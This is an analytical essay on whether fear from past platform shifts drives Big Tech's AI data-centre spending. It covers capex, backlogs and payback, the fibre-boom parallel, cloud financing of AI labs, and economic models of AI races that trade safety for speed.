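In April 2022, before Microsoft agreed to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Nadella wrote to senior colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became Microsoft. Musk's lawyer presented the email in May 2026, and GeekWire reported it from the court's audio stream.

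When IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, it used an operating system from Microsoft, then a small company, and let Microsoft keep the rights and sell the software to other manufacturers. Competitors soon made compatible PCs that needed Microsoft's software but not IBM's hardware, and control of the industry passed from IBM to Microsoft.

Nadella's email is the closest thing from Microsoft to the evidence needed to support the claim. He wrote it privately, as chief executive, before a very large investment, and he referred to an earlier platform shift. But Microsoft won that shift, so Nadella was drawing a warning from another company's loss to his own. Because winners can also learn from losers' experience, comparing companies that lost earlier shifts with companies that won them could miss some inherited fear.

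IBM's PC set the industry standard, but IBM then lost control of that standard. Nadella was more afraid of depending on OpenAI than of being absent from AI. By April 2022, Microsoft had already agreed to invest up to $3 billion in OpenAI and had a licence to its technology.

When asked in court what he had meant, Nadella said he wanted Microsoft to remain self-sufficient, Oninvest reported. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door", a term for a choice that is hard to reverse. Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to give up scarce computing power. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he wanted access to what the partnership produced while Microsoft continued to build its own knowledge.

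Fear of dependence can make a company more reluctant to spend. In another email, Nadella complained that Microsoft was only a thin layer on top of the chipmaker Nvidia, while OpenAI held the intellectual property. He thought it made no sense to spend so much money without controlling the company's future. That is a reason to invest less or demand better terms. Microsoft had sought rights to OpenAI's technology since its early contracts, according to Digital Today.

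The same fear later led Microsoft to spend more. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* reported that Microsoft launched three AI models that compete with OpenAI's, and that its licence to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. A company that develops substitutes for a partner's models after paying for them pays twice for similar work. This may be wasteful for the industry but could be reasonable insurance for the firm.

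Nadella's worry, as he wrote it, was about who would control the technology, and putting another $10 billion into OpenAI increased Microsoft's dependence on it, at least at first. The Next Web goes beyond what he wrote when it calls the investment in OpenAI a "survival bet" and argues that he believed Microsoft would otherwise become irrelevant.

Nadella was still concerned about powerful suppliers in June 2026, when he publicly warned against the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026). He was also promoting cheaper models and more control for users, so the warning helped him sell Microsoft's alternative.

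### The return Microsoft expected

Musk's lawyers also questioned Nadella about a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent to the board in January 2023. Smith projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote provided for an increase of 20% a year from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) described the $92 billion as a goal. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

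A return of that size would justify a lot of risk. If the $13 billion investment would return either $92 billion immediately or nothing, Microsoft would break even on average with a 14% chance of success. If the $92 billion would come after ten years, and Microsoft could earn 10% a year elsewhere, it would need about a 37% chance. A calm manager who gave OpenAI a 50% chance of success would have invested in either case, even without counting the cloud revenue that Hood expected.

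Expected profit could thus explain the investment even if fear played no part. But the company's figures may have been too hopeful. ChatGPT was less than two months old and a sensation, and managers have a reason to show their board optimistic numbers when it is considering a large investment.

Fear of competitors is easier to see in November 2023, when Nadella offered to hire Altman and his colleagues after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in the company. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them all to leave and "go to our competition". He would have seen this immediate danger even if Microsoft had never lost the phone market.

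### Digital Equipment and the uses of history

At a company meeting in 2025, Nadella told employees that he was "haunted" by the story of Digital Equipment Corporation, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft faces an identity crisis*, citing The Verge. Digital Equipment sold minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than IBM's mainframes, and in the late 1980s it was the world's second-largest computer company. It adapted badly to PCs, and the PC maker Compaq bought it in 1998. The comparison expresses a fear of missing the shift altogether. Nadella added that the product categories Microsoft had loved for 40 years "may not matter".

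His audience had reasons to be anxious, because Microsoft had recently cut more than 9,000 jobs while reporting excellent results and spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. A story about a great company that disappeared helps a chief executive explain why a very profitable firm has to change. The data-centre spending was also already well under way, so the remark cannot show what started it.

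Nadella expressed a different regret about phones in an October 2023 interview. He described leaving the phone business as one of his most difficult decisions and thought Microsoft might have found a way to make it work. If the lesson he took from phones was that Microsoft gave up too soon, it would do more to make him slow to cut AI spending than quick to begin it.

### Pressure and fear at OpenAI

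Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI through its financing. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, wrote in notes from the period that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI needed to reach that target to justify Microsoft's next investment, of as much as $10 billion. GeekWire reported that OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation and its business with corporate customers. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best.

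This is good evidence that an investor can push a lab to move faster. It doesn't show that OpenAI did less safety work as a result, since a company can hire salespeople without taking anyone away from testing. Microsoft may also have wanted revenue simply because investors usually do.

OpenAI's founders feared falling behind DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and this fear had little to do with past platforms. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists emails about DeepMind. In December 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high". In January 2018 he warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". By December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically,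 and he thought it needed billions of dollars a year. In October 2020 Altman told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft still seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise".

The founders wrote these private messages before OpenAI's success, and they sound more alarmed than anyone in the Microsoft emails. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) and worried about who would control it. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other founders, wrote to Musk in 2017 that they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Belief in AGI can therefore start a race even among people who have not missed an earlier platform. It also gives them a moral argument for speed, because they can tell themselves that the world will be safer if they build AGI first.

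### Google and Meta on spending too little

On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, Pichai made the best-known public case for heavy spending. Capital Brief quoted him as saying that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that data centres last a long time, and that if Google built too many, it could use them for other parts of its business.

Pichai compared the consequences of overbuilding and underbuilding without giving the odds of either. His reasoning resembles minimax regret, a decision rule that ignores probabilities. It could equally be an ordinary forecast, since Google can reuse spare capacity, which makes overbuilding cheaper. He did not appeal to any earlier platform shift. Investor pressure does not explain his position well, because Alphabet's shares fell 5% as investors worried about the spending he was defending.

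The claim that fear drove companies like Google came from outsiders judging the companies' motives. Analysts at Barclays said fear of missing out was driving the competition to build data centres, and compared the construction with the laying of too much fibre-optic cable during the dot-com boom, according to Asia Business Daily's *Overinvestment Is Better*.

Zuckerberg was more open about the possible waste. In an interview that July, he said there was a meaningful chance that many companies were building too much and would later find they had spent billions of dollars more than necessary. He still considered each company's decision rational, because one that fell behind would lack the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. Spending can therefore be rational for each company even when the industry as a whole spends too much. On a podcast in September 2025, he went further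 and accepted the risk that Meta itself would overinvest. He said it would be "very unfortunate" if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he thought the greater risk was being too slow.

Mark Zuckerberg connects AI with an earlier loss more often than any other executive. In his July 2024 letter about giving away Meta's models, he complained that Apple taxed developers, applied arbitrary rules and blocked new features. A few days later, on stage with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he swore as he recalled how often platform owners had told him he could not build something. In January 2025, he guessed on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta would make about twice as much profit if Apple dropped its rules.

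Zuckerberg had something to gain from these complaints, because Meta wanted developers to adopt its Llama models and many developers resent Apple's fees. But the grievance is probably sincere, since he had made a similar argument to colleagues in his 2015 email about virtual reality, long before he had a language model to promote. It is less certain that the grievance drives Meta's AI budget. The 2015 email was about headsets, and resentment of Apple better explains why Meta would want its own models, or models that nobody controls, than how much it spends on them.

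### Explanations in 2026

When the companies announced their budgets in early 2026, executives talked mostly about customers and opportunities. Pichai said in February that Alphabet was investing to meet customer demand and pursue growing opportunities. The next day, Andy Jassy justified Amazon's plans by citing strong demand for its existing services and opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and predicted a strong long-term return. When announcing Meta's results in January, Zuckerberg said he looked forward to progress towards personal superintelligence.

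None of these explanations depends on a past defeat. The change in tone from 2024 onward may be genuine, since customers were buying more AI services by then. Or executives may have noticed that investors are more comfortable with spending when customer orders, rather than fear, drive it. Earnings calls are poor evidence for deciding between the two.

Apple's decision to rely on Google's AI models is more informative than anything its executives said. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple's models, including those behind a new version of Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models. Apple will reportedly pay about $1 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what its competitors spend on data centres. Zuckerberg learned from his experience with Apple to avoid relying on a competitor in this way. Apple can accept it more easily because it still controls the iPhone and can change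 suppliers if the leading models remain close substitutes. Microsoft was in a weaker position in 2022, when it had given OpenAI computing power that its own teams needed and had no comparable models of its own.

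## Spending records and the question of overinvestment

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2023 and expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. By autumn 2026, three of the four were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. Whether they are overinvesting depends mainly on how much the new data centres will earn and how long the chips inside them will last.

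### Capex and cash flow

The table gives capex by calendar year in billions of dollars. Microsoft's and Meta's figures include some long leases. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | −9.1 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 | −42.4 in the year to September 2026 |
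| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 | positive |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | −2.1 in the third quarter of 2026 |

Alphabet expects its capex to reach $300 billion in 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). On its earnings call, Amazon forecast a "significant" increase over 2026 (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026, a rate of over $200 billion a year. In July, analysts estimated the four companies' combined 2027 capex at nearly $950 billion (PYMNTS, 2026, *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*).

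Alphabet's capex rose from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later, when it equaled 121% of the cash its operations brought in, as Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In that later quarter, Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. This spending will be hard to reverse. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reported that Alphabet's filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031.

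The negative cash flow in that quarter somewhat exaggerates the problem. Inventory, taxes, unpaid customer bills and similar items used $17.4 billion, whereas a year earlier they had added $3.8 billion. Without that swing, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Some of the inventory may be AI chips that Google plans to sell, although the company did not explain the increase. Over twelve months, free cash flow was still positive at $19.7 billion but had fallen by 73%.

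Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it announced these results, its worst trading day ever, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026). The fall is weak evidence that investors thought Alphabet was overinvesting, because the company had spent less than the $55.1 billion analysts expected, as 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) noted. Search revenue had also disappointed. Its growth slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter, and some investors feared that AI was taking business from Google's search engine.

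Neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut its spending plans after its shares fell, and both expect to spend more in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell by 7% in July after it raised its forecast for the year, and Amazon's fell by about 7% after its October results. Jason Lemire, an investment manager quoted by PYMNTS, said of investors' attitude to capex that "now it is the less the better". Investor pressure may have encouraged the boom at first, but it does not explain the spending of late 2026 well.

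### Customers and orders

The best evidence against overinvestment is that customers are buying the new capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%. Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48%. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue had grown 39% to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Andy Jassy told investors that customers were taking up AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

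The three companies also have large backlogs of signed orders. Microsoft's stood at $677 billion in September, up 73% in a year, according to its *FY27 Q1* earnings release, and Amazon's was $578 billion. Google Cloud's backlog rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion by April. Alphabet expected just over half of that to become revenue within two years, according to *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026).

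Microsoft could not build as fast as it wanted. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reported that Amy Hood blamed the company's lower-than-expected capex on late deliveries of outside capacity and said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The company's capex forecast for 2026 fell from $190 billion in April to about $170 billion in October.

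Orders explain Meta's spending much less well, because Meta earns its money from advertising and has no comparable cloud business. When an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg in April what signs he would look for to judge whether Meta was on track for a return on its AI investment, he replied, "That's a very technical question." He added that Meta's formula was to build products for billions of people and make money from them later. Meta's existing business is strong, with revenue up 26% in the third quarter, and AI probably helps it choose advertisements, but the company has no order book to justify spending $140 billion.

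Companies that do have orders can also overestimate demand. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a review of the evidence for an AI bubble, warns that buyers of scarce chips may order twice what they need and cancel later. Orders are also concentrated. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, so much of that backlog depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

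Some of the increase in capital spending buys no extra capacity. In April, Satya Nadella attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to higher component prices. Companies that compete for the same chips and memory push up each other's costs. The cloud companies would be better off as a group if they all bought more slowly, but for society the higher prices are mostly a transfer from their shareholders to their suppliers' shareholders.

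The money for this spending eventually has to come from businesses and consumers that use AI. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on their annual reports. In 2025, 11% had built AI deeply into their business and another 10% were using it in production. The combined share had risen from 5% in 2022, but two-thirds of these companies were technology firms. The study found no link between adoption and revenue per employee. Companies building data centres are assuming that the rapid growth in adoption will continue.

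### What the assets must earn

A fully booked data centre can still lose money. Wang and Chen give a simple payback condition:

AI revenue each year ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + required return × invested capital

The first term spreads the purchase price over the years the assets stay useful. Running costs include electricity, cooling and staff. The last term is what investors could have earned by putting the same money elsewhere.

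Suppose a company has bought $200 billion of assets, pays $20 billion a year to run them and needs a 10% return. If the assets last five years, it needs $80 billion of revenue a year: $40 billion to replace them, $20 billion to run them and $20 billion for investors. If they last three years, replacement costs about $67 billion a year and the company needs about $107 billion.

The assumed life of servers matters more as companies spend a larger share of their money on chips. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes into short-lived assets, up from half a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). An old chip that still works may become uneconomic because newer ones do the same job with less electricity. Alphabet and Microsoft have assumed a six-year life for their servers. In 2025, Amazon shortened its assumption for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was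 changing quickly.

Sundar Pichai's argument that Google could put surplus capacity to other uses is therefore more convincing for buildings and power connections than for chips. But because chips are short-lived, a company has more chances to change course. It can put up a building first and order the chips when it knows more about demand, which preserves some of the option value of waiting. If it buys too many chips, the mistake is expensive but lasts only a few years.

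The $80 billion covers a single year's purchases. A company that spent $200 billion every year on the same terms would need $360 billion of AI revenue in the fifth year. By then it would be spending $200 billion a year to replace assets and $100 billion to run them, and it would owe investors $60 billion on the assets' remaining value. Today's profits include little of this cost. Alphabet's depreciation, the part of past capex it counts as a cost, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its capex.

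The companies do not report enough about AI revenue for a proper test of the condition, but their cloud revenue allows a rough check. On the assumptions above, a company needs yearly revenue equal to 40% of its capex if the assets last five years, and about 53% if they last three. The next table applies these ratios to 2025 capex. The last column is the increase in cloud revenue from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four to give a yearly rate. All figures are in billions of dollars.

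| Company | 2025 capex | Needed with a five-year life | Needed with a three-year life | Added cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 91 | 37 | 49 | 62 |
| Amazon | 128 | 51 | 68 | 52 |
| Microsoft | 118 | 47 | 63 | 43 |

Alphabet passes on either assumption. With a five-year life, Amazon just breaks even and Microsoft falls slightly short, but both fall well short with a three-year life. The comparison is crude. Some of the new revenue has nothing to do with AI, and Google's includes chip sales. But Amazon's capex also includes warehouses and satellites, and Microsoft's data centres also support Office products whose revenue the table leaves out.

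The rough check doesn't clearly show that these three companies overinvested in 2025 from their own standpoint. Their later spending is harder to justify. If the assets last five years, Amazon's 2026 capex would require about $88 billion of extra yearly revenue. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027, which would add roughly $74 billion to its current yearly rate of $184 billion. Even on that forecast, revenue could take more than a year to catch up with Amazon's 2026 spending.

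A company that fails the test has not necessarily overspent. Wang and Chen point out that part of cloud companies' capex is defensive, because a company that doesn't build may lose customers it already has. As in the two-firm game, avoiding that loss is a real benefit, even though it adds nothing to revenue. The industry as a whole may still be wasting money when a company passes, because some of that company's revenue growth may come from taking market share from rivals, as Google Cloud has been doing to Amazon and Microsoft.

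### The telecom fibre boom

Investors who worry about AI often point to the fibre-optic cable that American telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. Congress had opened the industry to more competition in 1996, and newer companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Level 3 rushed to build networks. Many people in the industry believed WorldCom's claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, traffic would have grown almost 2,000-fold in three years. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was doubling about once a year, which would make it grow about eightfold over the same period.

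Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre, so companies needed less new cable than they had planned. Most of the fibre sat unused and prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Lucent, which made network equipment, had lent its customers money to buy its products and lost heavily when those customers failed. The cables later carried broadband and streaming video, so society got some use from them, though many of the people who had paid for them were ruined.

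AI companies are in some respects better placed than the fibre companies were. Much of the fibre had no customer during the boom, whereas Amazon and Microsoft are selling capacity as soon as they can install it. The large technology companies also have other profitable businesses, while many of the fibre companies depended on borrowed money and a single line of business. The difference in borrowing is shrinking, however, since Alphabet's long-term debt grew almost sixfold in the year to September 2026.

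An AI glut could leave society with much less than the telecom glut did, because chips lose their value faster than fibre. Fibre that nobody needed in 2001 was still useful in 2010, but surplus AI chips in 2027 will be close to worthless by 2036. The buildings and power connections would survive, but they are a shrinking share of what Microsoft buys.

The fibre boom also shows that companies can overbuild without having missed an earlier platform shift. Most of the new network companies were too young to have missed one. They overbuilt because they believed a bad forecast, could borrow easily and paid too little attention to how much fibre their competitors were laying. Even if AI companies prove to have built far too much, fear left over from missing the shift to smartphones need not have been the cause.

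### Whether past lateness predicts spending

The table sets each company's record in earlier platform shifts beside two measures of how hard it is spending.

| Company | Record in earlier shifts | Capex as a share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 2026 forecast compared with 2023 capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Depended on Apple and Google in phones | 54% | 5.0 times |
| Microsoft | Lost search and phones, recovered in cloud | 49% | 4.1 times |
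| Alphabet | Won search and phones, late to cloud | 40% | 6.2 times |
| Amazon | Led in cloud, failed with its own phone | 38% | 4.6 times |

The two measures rank the companies differently. Meta and Microsoft spend the most as a share of revenue, as one would expect if inherited fear drives capex, but since 2023 Alphabet has increased its capex the most and Microsoft the least. Neither measure is clearly better. Amazon's share looks low partly because its retail business brings in so much revenue, and Alphabet's growth looks high partly because its capex started from a modest level.

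Apple has more at stake than most companies, since the iPhone is one of the most valuable platforms ever built. Yet its capex was about $13 billion in the financial year ending September 2025, or 3% of revenue. Alphabet had similar revenue in 2025 and spent seven times as much. Apple had the money to spend more, since it bought back about $90 billion of its own shares that year. In the ratings by Yu and colleagues, it is the only one of the seven largest American technology companies that has not had the top score for AI use since 2023.

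Apple won the shift to smartphones, so its low spending fits the claim, but there are simpler explanations. Apple can license AI models from Google, it has no cloud business that rents computing to other companies, and its capital spending doesn't include the computing it rents. Apple's example shows only that owning a threatened platform does not force a company to build as much as its competitors.

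Adding Apple brings the sample to five companies. If Meta and Microsoft count as past losers and the other three as past winners, chance alone would put the two losers at the top of the spending ranking one time in ten. Choosing between several measures of spending makes a chance match more likely. The labels are also debatable, because almost every large technology company has suffered some defeat. Amazon wrote off $170 million in 2014, mostly on its failed Fire Phone, Google was late to cloud computing, and Apple lost most of the PC market to Microsoft.

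IBM and Oracle were both late to the cloud, but their capital spending differs widely. Oracle spent $21 billion in the financial year that ended in May 2025 and planned about $50 billion for the following year, while IBM spent under $2 billion in 2024. Oracle had a very large contract with OpenAI to fulfil, and IBM had nothing similar. In this pair, orders predict spending much better than being late to the cloud does.

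Companies in this group that sell computing to others tend to spend heavily. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle all sell it on a large scale, while Apple does not. Yu and colleagues similarly found no link between adopting AI and capex across the S&P 500, and traced the technology sector's heavy capex to fewer than six firms. Most companies that worry about missing AI can rent it. Meta is the main exception to the pattern because it spends like a cloud company without being one. Zuckerberg's complaints about Apple make Meta the best candidate for spending driven by inherited fear, but his pursuit of superintelligence could also explain it.

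### How the money reaches the frontier labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have never lost a platform, but cloud companies have paid for much of their growth, usually by investing in them and contracting to supply their computing. Early deals also included some form of exclusivity. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and was its only cloud supplier until January 2025. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, and became its "primary cloud and training partner" (Grogan 2026, *The End of the Foundation Model Era*).

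Later deals were less exclusive and much larger. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing AWS contract.

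Grogan argues that these arrangements inflate spending and valuations. An ordinary investor wants a start-up to keep its computing bills low, but an investor that also sells the start-up its computing earns more when those bills rise. The higher bills then help justify a higher valuation in the next funding round. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion by February 2026, using its own estimates because there was no market price.

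The conflict of interest is real, but Grogan takes the argument too far. In March 2026 he said the era of companies built on large general-purpose models was over. Anthropic's revenue has since reached $17 billion in a single quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier. With that much coming from customers, the company is not merely returning its investors' money to them. Outside investors also bought shares at the higher valuations.

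Herrera reports that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That is about $7 billion a year, so even Microsoft's full $5 billion investment would cover less than nine months. Anthropic's customers or new investors have to pay for the remaining six years or so. The yearly amount is about 5% of Azure's current yearly revenue.

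The labs' investors and suppliers are exposed to each other in other ways. A technology company's reported profit can rise or fall by billions of dollars when its stakes in other companies change in value. Amazon's profit in the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic. If a lab could not pay for the computing it had ordered, a supplier that had also invested in it would lose a customer, part of its backlog and much of the value of its stake at once. Lucent was in a similar position with the telecom companies it had financed, although those companies had far less revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic have.

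The labs must grow to pay for these contracts. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 showed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annual revenue, which is $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would be about $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic now takes in. Its customers have made no matching commitments, and most can leave when they like.

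Inherited fear probably did not create these obligations. Anthropic signed its contracts because it expected to need the computing capacity. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing, which suggests that capacity was scarce. Fear at the cloud companies could still have contributed by making them more willing to build capacity and finance the labs. A lab that has signed a contract owes the money regardless of why the supplier offered it.

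Competition makes the payments harder to meet. 鲍 reports that Amazon's cloud now sells models from OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX and several Chinese companies side by side, and that Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years. That should reduce the cloud companies' fear of depending on a single lab. But it also means customers can easily switch between labs, which must keep paying for computing even when they delay a new model.

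## Models of races in which speed costs safety

A lab that owes its suppliers billions of dollars a year loses money whenever it holds back a finished model for more testing. Economists and philosophers have modelled this conflict between speed and safety as a race in which competitors can go faster by taking less care, and an accident would harm all of them. These models help explain when competition would make firms careless, but they don't measure how careless real labs are, because the modellers chose most of the numbers themselves.

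### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.

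How much safety a team gives up depends on its "enmity", meaning how much it minds a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams can see each other's skill and the best one leads by 0.2. If it is too careful, the second team can overtake it by taking more risk. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to try:

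safety level = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it can raise this level to 0.4. The second team would then have to cut its own level to 0.2 to overtake the leader, which would give it a 20% chance of winning safely. It would gain nothing by doing so, because staying second gives it a 40% chance of a safe outcome that it values half as much as winning.

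Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1, skill varies evenly between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five would each choose 0.2. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and a team with many rivals is less likely to win, so it gives up less by cutting precautions. The danger is smaller when skill counts for more. If skill varied twice as much, two teams would take full precautions, because cutting safety a little would rarely decide the race.

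Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger. A team that sees it is far ahead can be careful, but close races are more common. When two teams with an enmity of 1 can see each other's skill, the average gap between them is only a third, so the winner's average safety level falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

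### Why a worse disaster may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the competitors in a race would not all stop, however bad the possible disaster. Tan had two countries in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for two firms.

Suppose a new AI system is worth $100 billion to the first firm to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs $10 billion. Whichever firm deploys, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each firm $2 trillion. The table shows a firm's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

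| | Prize | Cost of deployment | Disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads | +90 | −10 | −200 | −120 |
| Firm follows | 0 | 0 | −200 | −200 |

Leading is better by $80 billion. The expected cost of disaster is the same in both rows, so it makes no difference to the choice. In symbols, π is the chance that the system is safe, V the prize, I the cost of deployment and D the cost of disaster to each firm:

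- Leading is worth πV − I − (1 − π)D.
- Following is worth −(1 − π)D.
- The difference is πV − I, which does not contain D.

If the disaster were ten times as costly, leading would still be better by $80 billion. But both firms would prefer that nobody deployed, because each would then lose nothing.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which firms deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, it runs from about $11 billion to $233 billion. Below that range, the prize does not cover the cost of deployment, and above it, the prize exceeds the expected damage from a disaster. A costlier disaster widens the region by raising only its upper limit.

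For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI accident would slow the race. Firms would come to think a disaster would be worse, but how bad they think it would be doesn't affect their decision. An accident would help only if it led governments to change what firms gain or lose by deploying.

All of this assumes that if one firm holds back, the other will still deploy, and just as dangerously. If the rival instead used the extra time for testing, and this cut the chance of disaster from 10% to below 6%, waiting would cost the firm less than $120 billion and would be the better choice.

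The rival might also not deploy at all. In the example, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 60% likely to deploy. A worse disaster then does restrain the firm, because holding back might avoid the disaster altogether. Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its enemy is also deterred, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

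A valuable second place also weakens the incentive to race, although the cost of disaster still doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. If the follower received 45% of the $100 billion prize, leading would bring in only $9 billion more than following, which is less than the cost of deployment.

A firm's confidence in its own safety work has the opposite effect. If the firm thinks its rival's system has a 15% chance of causing disaster, against 10% for its own, following has an expected cost of $300 billion, and leading is $180 billion better. Tan calls the extra $100 billion a "saviour premium". The premium grows with the cost of disaster, so the people most worried about AI may have the most reason to hurry. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly about DeepMind. If each firm thinks it is the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them is wrong.

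### When danger restrains the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Tan, they found that two players can both hold back if the harm from an unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of being first, because neither then gains by racing ahead.

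Tan's example can show why the two conclusions differ. If both firms hold back, each ends with nothing. A firm that breaks away can expect to lose $120 billion, so it has no reason to do so unless it is already sure its rival will deploy, in which case it should deploy first. If the disaster cost each firm only $500 billion, breaking away would bring an expected gain of $30 billion and restraint would collapse. Tan says the conclusions differ because Abraham and her colleagues modelled the choice before a race begins, while his own model starts with the race under way. Whether each firm still believes the other could stop probably matters more.

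In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to improve their AI, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but racing cannot last if it is high, because a firm would rather pause. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or pause, depending on what each expects the other to do.

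Suppose that racing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half that speed. If both firms slow down to keep pace with safety, they give up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. They are still better off than if both race, provided that racing carries a risk of disaster of more than about 5% a year. This holds even if the firms care only about their own future profits.

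Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm with a secret model can build up a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made the race more dangerous, but their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Information about a rival is more useful when a firm can respond to its rival slowing down by slowing down too.

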